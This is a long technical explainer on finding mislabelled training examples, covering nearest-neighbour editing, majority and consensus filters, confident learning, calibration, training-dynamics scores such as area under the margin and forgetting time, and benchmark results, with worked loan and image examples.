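Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a reward model, which scores a model's answers according to human preferences. Raters see two answers to a request and choose the better one. A common type of reward model predicts that a rater will choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))). If 70% of raters choose A, its score should be about 0.85 higher than B's. This difference is the same whether everyone prefers A but raters choose B by mistake 30% of the time, or 30% of people really prefer B, perhaps because it is longer and more detailed.

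Asking more people does not help distinguish the two explanations, because two raters would agree 58% of the time under either one. Asking the same people again is more informative, because careless raters would repeat their earlier choices only 58% of the time, while raters with settled opinions would nearly always repeat them. Raters who prefer detailed answers should also choose them in other comparisons.

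A rater may be consistent but wrong, for example by repeatedly preferring a confident answer that contains a factual error. Checking the facts would expose that mistake, but no check can establish whether a short answer is better than a detailed one for people who want different things. Averaging their choices into one score favours the majority. A developer who wants to serve both groups has to record who made each choice and let the predicted preference depend on the rater or group, as Chew and colleagues recommend for labels on which people legitimately differ.

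## How do filters built on held-out predictions find mislabelled examples?

A held-out filter trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. If a prediction differs from an example's observed label, the filter flags the label as possibly wrong and removes the example before the final classifier is trained. Each example must be held out from the model that predicts its label, because a flexible model can memorise a wrong label during training and then predict it.

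Where classes overlap, these filters also delete correct labels that happen to be unusual among similar examples.

### Nearest-neighbour editing

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trace this kind of filter to D. L. Wilson, who in 1972 classified each training example by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours. He kept only the examples whose labels matched the vote and used them in a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. In 1976 Tomek extended the method by repeating it with increasing numbers of neighbours.

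Suppose that all the examples in a region are truly positive, but a random 20% are labelled negative. A mislabelled example survives Wilson's editing only if at least two of its three neighbours are also mislabelled, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The editing removes correctly labelled examples under the same condition, so it also discards 10.4% of them. The share of wrong labels in the region falls from 20% to 2.8%, which greatly helps a classifier that copies the label of a single neighbour. If the wrong labels are clustered, however, they can outvote the correct labels around them, even in Tomek's later rounds.

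Editing also deletes data when no label is wrong, as in the running example, where it removes 19.2% of a very large training set. This can still help the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which otherwise copies unusual labels. At x = 0.5, 73% of the original examples are positive, compared with 93% of those that remain. But a bank that estimated default probabilities from the edited data would be far too confident.

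### Filtering by majority or consensus

Brodley and Friedl generalized editing to work with any learning algorithm. They split the training set into four parts and train several different algorithms on three of them. Each resulting classifier tags every example in the fourth part whose observed label differs from its prediction. They repeat this until each part has been held out, so that every example has been checked with every algorithm.

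A majority filter removes an example if more than half of the detectors tag it. A consensus filter removes it only if they all do. The final classifier then trains on the remaining examples, using one of the detectors' algorithms or a different one. Filters use several algorithms because all their predictions should differ from a wrong label, while only some may differ from the correct label of an exceptional example.

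Suppose three detectors each wrongly flag 20% of the correct labels and miss 20% of the wrong ones. A majority filter makes a mistake on a label when at least two of the detectors do. If the detectors err independently, this happens for 10.4% of the correct labels and 10.4% of the wrong ones, by the same calculation as for Wilson's editing.

If three detectors each err independently with probability 0.2, a consensus filter discards a correct example only when all three err, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. It keeps a mislabelled example when at least one detector misses it, which has probability 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

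Detectors often fail on the same examples, such as those that are rare or close to a class boundary. The middle row of the table is for a case where all three detectors are wrong about the same one example in ten and err independently on the rest. Each detector's overall error rate is still 20%.

| Detectors' errors | Majority: wrongly discarded | Majority: missed errors | Consensus: wrongly discarded | Consensus: missed errors |
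|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| One example in ten defeats all three | 13.1% | 13.1% | 10.1% | 36.8% |
| Always on the same examples | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Shared errors remove most of the protection that consensus gives to correct examples. In the middle row, the wrongly discarded rate for consensus is almost thirteen times as high as it is with independent errors.

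### Results on five datasets

Brodley and Friedl tested the filters on five datasets prone to labelling errors. The dataset with the most classes contained satellite measurements of vegetation at 3,398 places, each labelled with one of 11 types of land cover. The other four covered credit applications, image patches from outdoor scenes (two datasets) and the severity of bush fires. The detectors were a decision tree, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear machine, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

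Experts identified classes that people were likely to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and labels were swapped only between those classes. At a nominal noise level of 20%, each example in a confusable pair of land-cover classes had a 20% chance of receiving the other label. This changed 14.2% of all land-cover labels, because some classes were not in any pair. The test labels received no added noise. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, using one final classifier for each dataset.

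| Dataset and final classifier | No added noise, no filter | 20% noise, no filter | 20% noise, majority filter | 20% noise, consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, nearest neighbour | 87.3% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| Credit, linear machine | 83.5% | 78.4% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Road images, decision tree | 80.0% | 68.2% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| Building scenes, nearest neighbour | 96.2% | 86.1% | 93.5% | 92.6% |
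| Fire severity, decision tree | 62.0% | 60.1% | 71.4% | 68.1% |

On the first four datasets, filtering recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the added noise. The fire-severity result is misleading because the filter removed nearly all the fires.

Filtering improved accuracy but discarded a lot of data. On land cover at a nominal 5% noise, the majority filter removed about 569 of the 3,063 training examples. These included about 101 of the 106 examples that Brodley and Friedl had corrupted, but also 16% of the other examples. The nearest-neighbour classifier still reached 87.3% accuracy, the same as without added noise.

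Some of the other 468 discarded examples probably had wrong labels too. The land-cover labels came from three maps that agree on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface, and Brodley and Friedl had no independent way to check the labels. They counted only the planted errors as wrong, so the 16% figure may be too high.

The land-cover results also show that the detectors tended to err on the same examples. At a nominal 20% noise, the nearest-neighbour detector alone wrongly discarded 24% of the uncorrupted examples and missed 24% of the planted errors. If all three detectors had erred at these rates, independently of each other, the consensus filter would have wrongly discarded 1.4% and missed 56%. The actual figures were 7% and 42%.

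At high noise levels, majority filters generally led to better classifiers than consensus filters, which suggests that keeping mislabelled examples did more harm than discarding good ones. On the credit data with a nominal 40% noise, the consensus filter missed 76% of the deliberately introduced errors, and accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 72.6% without a filter. At low noise levels, consensus filters sometimes did better. On the land-cover data with 5% noise, the decision tree's accuracy was 85.8% after a consensus filter and 83.3% after a majority filter. Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus filters when data are scarce and majority filters when data are plentiful.

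Filtering also made decision trees much smaller. On the land-cover data, a nominal 20% noise raised the number of leaves from 188 to 402, and a consensus filter reduced it to 195. On the road images, a filtered tree at 40% noise had 133 leaves, compared with 178 for an unfiltered tree without added noise. A smaller tree does not prove that the filter removed mistakes, because trees also shrink when they have fewer training examples. According to an analysis of a related method cited by Brodley and Friedl, the smaller training set alone accounts for about 42% of the shrinkage.

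Brodley and Friedl compared using three classifiers to filter the training labels with using them to vote on the final predictions. On land cover data with nominal 20% label noise, voting helped less than filtering. The nearest-neighbour classifier alone scored 76.5% without filtering and 85.0% after majority filtering, while a vote of three classifiers trained on unfiltered data scored 80.1%. Voting can correct only mistakes that most of the classifiers do not share, and all three had learned from the same wrong labels. Filtering by consensus and then voting gave 85.4%.

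Filtering helped less, or not at all, in other cases. On the land cover data, at a nominal noise level of 10%, voting scored 85.6% without a filter, compared with 85.3% after a majority filter. On the building scenes at the same noise level, voting without a filter scored 95.2%, compared with 94.7% for the filtered nearest-neighbour classifier.

### How a filter can erase a class

The fire-severity data contain weather measurements, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed, for 3,833 days in north-west Victoria, Australia. The label is 1 for a day without a fire and 2 to 8 for fires of increasing severity. Brodley and Friedl ran the majority filter on these data before adding any noise. The table shows the average number of training examples in each class.

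| Severity | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fire) | 2,481 | 2,095.5 |
| 2 | 373 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 273 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 174 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 101 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 35 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.1 |

The filter removed 95% of the fires and 16% of the fire-free days. The decision tree's measured accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, even though the tree had almost no fires left to learn from. About 72% of days had no fire, so a rule that always predicts "no fire" would have scored at least as well.

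The detectors evidently could not predict a fire's severity reliably from the weather measurements. About half of the errors on the original data were fires that the classifier took for fire-free days. Brodley and Friedl suggest that either the features cannot separate the severity levels or the original ratings were too subjective for any filter to work. The filter tags the same examples in either case. Adding noise to the fire labels made little difference, because the filter was already discarding nearly all the examples with those labels.

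A better detector would not fully solve this problem. With the two normal curves and a default rate of 10%, even a filter that used the best possible classifier would delete 54% of the defaults and only 1.8% of the repaid loans, although every label was correct. This loss may not show in overall accuracy, so anyone using a filter should compare the class counts before and after filtering, and check separately how well the final classifier recognises the rare class.

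### Confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which flagged labels for the audit of ten test sets, uses predicted probabilities instead of votes. It sets a separate threshold for each class, so it does not flag a whole class just because the model generally gives that class low probabilities.

The method needs only the observed labels and held-out predicted probabilities, which can come from any model. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class among examples with that observed label. The method counts an example as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If an example reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, it is left out of the count.

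Suppose a bank has ten loans, six labelled "repaid" and four labelled "defaulted". The model gives the six an average repayment probability of 80% and the four an average default probability of 40%, so these averages are the thresholds for the two labels.

| Observed label | Predicted probability of default | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% | Repaid |
| Repaid | 30% | Neither |
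| Repaid | 60% | Defaulted |
| Defaulted | 68%, 44%, 42% | Defaulted |
| Defaulted | 6% | Repaid |

Confident learning flags two loans, one labelled "repaid" with a 60% probability of default and one labelled "defaulted" with a 6% probability. A filter that flagged every loan whose label differs from its more probable class would also flag the two defaulted loans with 44% and 42% probabilities of default. Confident learning does not flag those two because it uses a lower threshold for defaults.

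The counts form a matrix, which the method scales so that each row adds up to the number of loans with that observed label:

| Observed label | Counted as repaid | Counted as defaulted | Scaled: truly repaid | Scaled: truly defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Defaulted | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

By this estimate, 2.2 of the ten labels are wrong. The matrix also gives an estimate of the transition matrix. For example, 1.2 of the 4.2 loans that truly defaulted, or 29%, are labelled "repaid".

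Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's default rule removes the flagged examples, here two loans. Other versions use the scaled counts to decide how many examples to remove. One removes the estimated number of mistakes from each observed class, starting with the examples whose own label has the lowest probability. Another removes the estimated number for each pair of observed label and other class, starting with the examples where the other class's probability exceeds the observed label's by the most. A more cautious version removes only the examples that both rules select.

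Removing mislabelled examples changes the balance between classes, so the final training weights each class to compensate. The weight is the estimated number of examples that truly belong to the class, divided by the number of those with the correct label. In the loan example, repaid loans get a weight of 5.8/4.8, or 1.21, and defaults get a weight of 4.2/3, or 1.4.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, their method can find all the wrong labels without flagging any correct ones. The noise must be class-conditional, and correct labels must be common enough relative to wrong ones. In the simplest version of the proof, the model's predicted probabilities for each example must also equal the rates at which its true class receives each observed label. For instance, if 80% of true defaults are labelled correctly, the model must give every true default an 80% probability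 of default.

The thresholds allow some departure from these ideal probabilities. If a model halves its probabilities for one class, the threshold for that class also halves, so the same examples still reach it. Errors on individual examples also do no harm as long as they don't push a probability across a threshold.

Class overlap is a more serious departure, because applicants with identical features get the same probabilities whether or not they default. In the running example with clean labels, a model that outputs the true posteriors gives a threshold of 77.5% for each class. Confident learning then flags 5.3% of the examples, all correctly labelled, and estimates a noise rate of 7.5%. Flagging every example whose label disagrees with the model's prediction would remove 15.9%. The thresholds therefore reduce the number of false flags, but those that remain are still caused by overlap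 rather than noise.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 with added class-conditional noise, which matches the method's assumptions. Training on the cleaned data gave higher accuracy than seven competing methods for learning from wrong labels. On ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the fault is more in the list of classes than in the labelling.

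Human checks are a better measure of how often the flags are right. In Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's audit, crowd workers confirmed that an average of 51% of the flagged labels were wrong across the ten datasets. Deleting every flagged example without checking would therefore have removed many correctly labelled ones.

### Calibrating the detector

A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often labels are correct, so that 80% of the labels given a probability of 80% are correct. Many classifiers give common classes too high a probability and rare classes too low a probability, which makes correct labels in a rare class look suspicious. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tests whether calibrating the probabilities before ranking the labels avoids this.

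The paper illustrates the problem with 100 artificial examples, 10% of them from a minority class, with five labels flipped in each class. The ten labels that the uncalibrated detector rated least reliable included those of all the minority examples. After calibration, the detector flagged examples from both classes. In a collection of text messages, the five labels that the uncalibrated detector rated least reliable were all "spam", although three of them were correct. The calibrated detector also found advertisements labelled "legitimate".

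The main experiment in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) compared four detectors on the paper's 19 rule-labelled datasets. Two detectors used held-out predictions, and two used scores collected during or after ordinary training. After each detector's least trusted examples were removed, a classifier was trained on the rest and its loss was measured on clean test data.

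Calibration significantly improved the results of all four detectors. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, worked about equally well. Calibration also stopped the detectors from removing a disproportionate number of minority examples. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after about a hundred.

These gains depended on correctly labelled calibration data. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, the results scattered evenly around those of the uncalibrated detectors, so calibration had no clear effect in either direction. The experiment also used clean validation data to choose how many examples to remove and how to train the models. A bank with no verified labels could not expect the same improvement.

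The experiment's CleanLab detector, named after the software for confident learning, ranks labels by their average held-out probability. It leaves out confident learning's class thresholds, and because those thresholds correct some of the same bias as calibration does, calibration may add less to the full method.

Calibration also does not stop a filter from deleting correctly labelled examples of a rare class that truly overlaps with a common one. The best possible classifier is calibrated, yet a filter based on it would still delete many correctly labelled defaults. The calibration experiment assumes that an example's features fully determine its true class, so its results do not apply here.

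### Comparisons on tabular data

*Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, 2025) compared 20 detection methods on tabular data with artificial label noise and on a genomic dataset with known errors. Most methods did best at noise rates of about 20% to 30%. At those rates, the best filters found around 80% of the wrong labels, with a precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) of 0.58 to 0.65.

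In a dataset of 1,000 examples with 200 wrong labels, a filter that finds 160 of them (80%) with a precision of 0.6 flags about 267 examples. The other 107 are correct, so the filter wrongly discards 13% of the 800 correct examples. If both percentages stayed the same in a dataset of equal size with only 20 wrong labels, the filter would find 16 of them but also flag about 131 correct examples, and its precision would fall to 11%. A filter that works well on very noisy data may therefore be a poor way to clean a nearly correct dataset, unless someone checks each flag.

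Precision was also the weak point of the methods in general. Averaged over all methods, the share of wrong labels found ranged from 0.48 to 0.77, while precision ranged from 0.16 to 0.55. No method was best everywhere, but methods that combine several models often did better than those that use only one.

Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, tried to predict which detectors would suit a given dataset by training a small network to weight eight detectors according to 19 properties of the data, such as the number of classes and the correlations between features. On average, the weighted combination performed about as well as confident learning alone. It did better on one set of genetic variants and consistently worse on a dataset of chess positions, where the additional detectors seem to have reduced the benefit of a strong one.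 Detectors that look for outliers without using the labels contributed little, because a mislabelled example can have ordinary features.

The comparison is hard to interpret because of how Ali and colleagues created their noise. They trained a simple linear model on the original labels and changed the labels to which it gave the lowest probability. With two classes, a correct label that the model gave a probability of 10% is replaced by a wrong label with a probability of 90%. The wrong label fits the surrounding examples better than the correct one did, so a filter that removes labels that disagree with predictions is likely to keep it. This may partly explain why both methods tended to do worse at low noise rates, where such cases make up a larger share of the changed labels.

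Held-out predictions also have drawbacks, since four-fold cross-validation trains four models, each on three quarters of the data. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested whether held-out predictions are worthwhile on image and tabular data. Confident learning benefited from them, but most other methods did better with scores collected while a single model trained on all the data.

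## What does a neural network's training record reveal about wrong labels?

A neural network usually learns patterns shared by many examples before it memorises individual wrong labels. A record of its predictions during training can therefore show which labels are suspect, often without the separate models that a held-out filter needs. The record is most informative when wrong labels are scattered at random, and less so when they follow a pattern or when correctly labelled examples belong to a small class that the network learns late.

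A neural network passes an example's features through layers of adjustable weights and produces a number for each class, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the predicted probabilities. Training consists of many passes through the data, called epochs. After each small batch of examples, the algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss on that batch.

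### Memorisation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. The images then gave no help in predicting the labels, yet a network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for random labels, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time.

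They also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d features. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the network had. A fully trained network can therefore have almost no loss on a wrong label, just as on a correct one.

Later work has refined these findings without overturning them. The 2020 paper *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* reports experiments on networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so the networks had learned something about the images as well as memorising labels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses the random-label result to show that a network's size and design cannot explain why it works on new data.

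### Why patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised 20% to 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on validation data, which the network did not train on, peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation without making the network worse on real data.

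According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), networks learn correct labels before wrong ones because of how the weight changes combine. Suppose 80 of 100 similar bird photographs are labelled "bird" and the other 20 have wrong labels spread over nine other classes. The correct labels all push the weights in much the same direction, while the wrong ones push in nine directions and partly cancel out. Once the network confidently predicts "bird", the correct labels change the weights little. The wrong labels then account for most of the remaining loss, and the network starts to memorise them one by one.

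This is the origin of the small-loss assumption, that correctly labelled examples have lower training loss than mislabelled ones. The same mechanism can also make the assumption fail. If all 20 wrong labels are "dog", they push the network in the same direction, and it can learn them as a pattern. If a dataset has only three photographs of an unusual breed of dog, their correct labels may keep a high loss for a long time.

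A method that trains only on small-loss examples can discard all the correctly labelled data for a rare class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested such a method on skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. Early in training, the method discarded every correctly labelled example of two small classes, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Most of these correctly labelled examples had a higher loss than most of the mislabelled ones.

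Even with a good pretrained model, loss does not cleanly separate wrong labels from correct ones. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model whose weights it left unchanged. The loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, with the most overlap at 40% asymmetric noise. In an equal mixture of correct and wrong labels, an overlap of 61% means that the best rule based on loss would misjudge about 31% of them, which is still too many for automatic deletion. The paper overstates the problem, however, by calling 61% of the examples inseparable.

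### One training history and its scores

Most detectors reduce each example's training history to a single number. Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs, cats and birds, and three photographs have the label "dog". The first shows a dog of a common breed, the second a dog of a rare breed that looks like a cat, and the third a bird. Each cell below gives the probability of "dog", then the probability of the most likely other class.

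| Epoch | Common dog | Rare dog | Bird labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.90 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.06 |

The simplest score is the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the observed label. The logit margin is the observed label's logit minus the largest other logit. It equals ln(p/p′), where p′ is the highest probability assigned to any other class, and it is negative when the network predicts a different class.

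| Score | Common dog | Rare dog | Bird labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at epoch 5 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mean loss | 0.18 | 0.73 | 2.16 |
| Mean logit margin | 2.51 | 0.61 | −1.45 |
| Mean probability of "dog" | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Logit margin of mean probabilities | 1.99 | 0.55 | −0.93 |

At epoch 5 the network has memorised the wrong label, and the rare dog has the higher loss. All the averages still rank the bird as the most suspicious, because they include the earlier epochs.

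The last two rows use the same probabilities, averaged over the epochs. The score in the last row is the margin between these averages. For the bird, they are 0.27 for "dog" and 0.684 for "bird", so the score is ln(0.27/0.684), or −0.93.

### Area under the margin

The mean logit margin is better known as the area under the margin. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed it, along with a way to choose a cut-off without verified labels. Zero is a poor cut-off, since in the paper's CIFAR-100 test with 40% label noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative score.

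The method adds a fake class and moves a random set of training examples into it, about as many as a real class contains, so all of these examples have wrong labels. The network trains for about half of a normal run. The method then sets a cut-off at the score that 99% of the fake-class examples fall below, and flags any other example that scores at or below it. A second run, with different examples in the fake class, checks the ones moved in the first run.

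With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Training on only the correctly labeled images gave 9.7%. On WebVision50, a set of photographs with labels from web searches, removing the flagged images (17.8% of the set) lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8%.

The method did much worse when all the wrong labels in a class were the same. With 40% of each CIFAR-10 class relabelled as one other class, its error was 41.3%, compared with 43.7% without cleaning and 16.0% for the best competing method. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give every bird about a 40% probability of being a dog. The fake class gets only about 9%, so its examples have much lower margins than the mislabelled birds, and the cut-off misses many of those birds.

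### Hard examples that are worth keeping

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) plotted each training example's confidence, the mean probability the network gave its label across epochs, against its variability, the standard deviation of that probability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and the researchers found that many of these were mislabelled.

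An example's position depends on when training stops. After three epochs, the bird labelled "dog" has a confidence of 0.04 and a variability of 0.01, so it counts as hard to learn. After five epochs, these figures are 0.27 and 0.34, so it looks ambiguous. The rare dog's confidence after three epochs is 0.37.

Deleting every example that is hard to learn would remove useful data along with wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on different thirds of WinoGrande, a collection of questions about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Training on the hardest third gave 87.2% accuracy on a separately written test, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for all the data. However, people had carefully checked the WinoGrande labels, and the hardest third of a noisier collection would contain more mistakes.

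*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) introduced a score designed to separate mislabelled examples from rare ones. The team trained a network on half of the training data until it fitted every label, then continued training it on the other half alone. The score for an example in the first half is its forgetting time, the first epoch of the second stage after which the network never again predicts the example's observed label.

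The second half contains many correctly labelled birds, and training on them quickly changes the prediction for the bird labelled "dog" back to "bird". It may contain no dogs of the rare breed, so few examples affect the prediction for the rare dog. In a typical result, the network would forget the mislabelled bird after one epoch and the rare dog after ten, and would never forget the common dog.

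In a test with 20 broad classes made up of common and rare subclasses, the network learned examples from rare subclasses late, but how soon it forgot an example depended little on whether its subclass was rare. Maini and colleagues also flipped 10% of labels at random in several datasets and measured how often each score ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

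| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the network learned the label | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Mean probability | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| Forgetting time | 93.8% | 86.5% |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 95.8% | 92.6% |

Forgetting time was not the best single score on either dataset, although the paper's caption to these results says it outperformed the alternatives. Its advantage is more in which correct examples it removes. Removing the examples the network learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, while removing those it forgot first helped when labels were noisy. The method is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. If the rate is too low in the second stage, the network forgets nothing.

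Forgetting time distinguishes wrong labels from rare examples, but not from class overlap. When loan applicants with identical features have different labels, training on the second half of the data pulls the predictions for all of them towards the more common label. If the more common label is "repaid", the network forgets the "defaulted" labels whether they are clerical errors or real defaults. Other scores from the training record have the same limitation. Maini and colleagues exclude this problem from their mathematical analysis by assuming that all examples in a group have the same true label.

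### The Pickler benchmark

Each of these scores comes from a paper that compared it with only some of its rivals. Pickler and colleagues instead treated a detector as a combination of three choices and varied them separately:

- **In-sample or out-of-sample.** The scores come either from a network that trains on the example or from one that never sees it.
- **Disagreement measure.** This can be the loss, the logit margin or simply whether the prediction differs from the label.
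- **Aggregation.** The detector can use the last epoch, average the measure over all epochs, or average the probabilities first.

The area under the margin is an in-sample logit margin averaged over all epochs. The researchers believed nobody had tried eight combinations, including the logit margin of mean probabilities.

In the benchmark, every detector flags the same share of examples as the true noise rate. This makes the comparison fair, but a user would not normally know the noise rate. The benchmark measures the missed-error rate, which is the share of wrong labels that a detector fails to flag. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a detector with a missed-error rate of 6% flags 1,880 wrong labels and 120 correct ones. Flagging 2,000 labels at random would miss about 80% of the wrong labels.

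The benchmark has 17 settings. Six use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise or pairflip noise, in which all the mislabelled examples of a class get the label of one other class. Four use real labelling errors. The other seven add 20% symmetric noise to tabular data on subjects such as credit fraud and satellite measurements. Pickler and colleagues tuned the networks on noisy validation data, as a user without verified labels would have to. The table gives missed-error rates for eight of the image settings.

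| Dataset and noise | Last-epoch loss | Area under the margin | Area under the margin, out-of-sample | Mean probability | Margin of mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 13.3% | 8.3% | 18.7% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 12.6% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 49.3% | 22.2% | 35.5% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
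| CIFAR-10N, majority vote, 9% wrong | 33.9% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels, 40% wrong | 15.8% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, 38% wrong | 32.3% | 29.1% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% wrong | 43.8% | 37.7% | 39.2% | 33.1% | 35.1% |

No detector was best on every dataset, but the margin of mean probabilities was best or close to best on all the image datasets. It had less of an advantage on tabular data. On fetal heart rate recordings, it missed 30.6% of label errors, while CTRL, which clusters the training histories, missed 20.9% when combined with the logit margin. CTRL was unreliable on other data. With 20% pairflip noise, its best version missed 5.3% of label errors on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100.

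Margins help most with pairflip noise because they take the competing class into account. Suppose a network gives two photographs labelled "dog" a 35% probability of that label. For the first, the remaining probability is spread over many classes, the largest share being 10%. For the second, "bird" has 60%. Both photographs have the same loss, but their margins are 1.25 and −0.54 because only the second has a strong alternative label.

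Out-of-sample predictions did not reliably help. The area under the margin missed fewer errors with in-sample scores than with out-of-sample scores in 16 of the 17 settings. On the credit data, it missed 11.5% with in-sample scores and 25.3% with out-of-sample scores. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each network trained for out-of-sample predictions has less data to learn from, and that scores from different networks may not be comparable. Out-of-sample predictions did improve last-epoch scores on three tabular datasets where the networks had memorised many wrong labels, but averaging scores over the epochs helped more. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, confident learning with its usual out-of-sample predictions missed 23.1% of errors. When confident learning and the margin of mean probabilities both flagged the number of labels that confident learning chose, confident learning missed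 15.6% and the margin missed 3.3%.

Tuning with verified labels improved the best method only slightly. When the researchers chose which epochs to average using 10% of the training data, where they knew which labels were wrong, the method's missed-error rate on the worst CIFAR-10N labels fell from 12.6% to 11.5%.

Real errors were harder to find than random ones. The margin of mean probabilities missed 12.6% of the wrong labels when people had mislabelled 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, but only 5.7% with 50% symmetric noise. Most detectors did no better than chance on one Clothing1M class, in which 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were correct.

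The benchmark did not cover text, audio or transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It also did not test artificial instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the features of the individual example. The human labels in CIFAR-10N partly fill that gap, but researchers cannot vary how strongly the errors in them depend on the image to see which detector fails first.

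### Entropy and pretrained features

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposed an entropy-based score for medical images. Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes. Each epoch's entropy counts as positive if the network predicts the observed label and negative if it predicts another class, and the score is the sum over all epochs. In the example above, the score is 2.22 for the common dog, −0.09 for the rare dog and −1.59 for the bird labelled "dog".

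The formula gives little weight to a confident prediction that contradicts the label, because such a prediction has low entropy. At epoch 2, the network's near-certain prediction that the bird is not a dog contributes −0.27, while its uncertain prediction for the rare dog contributes −1.05. The score still works in this example because the network's predictions contradict the bird's label for longer.

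Li and colleagues also compared detectors that use pretrained models and need little or no training on the noisy data. SIMIFEAT applies nearest-neighbour editing to features from a pretrained model. LEMoN and DeFT use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. LEMoN compares an image and its label with neighbouring pairs, and DeFT learns a text description for each class and checks whether the image fits it. The pretrained model was not trained on the noisy labels, so it cannot have memorised them.

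The table shows F1 for finding wrong labels, where 100 is perfect. CIFAR-100N has human labelling errors. The chest X-ray labels came from written reports and were judged correct or wrong by the majority view of five radiologists. The skin images had 20% artificial label noise, based on which classes a reference network confused.

| Detector | CIFAR-100N | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
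| Signed entropy | 81.4 | 83.6 | 59.4 |
| Area under the margin | 74.5 | 80.3 | 57.2 |
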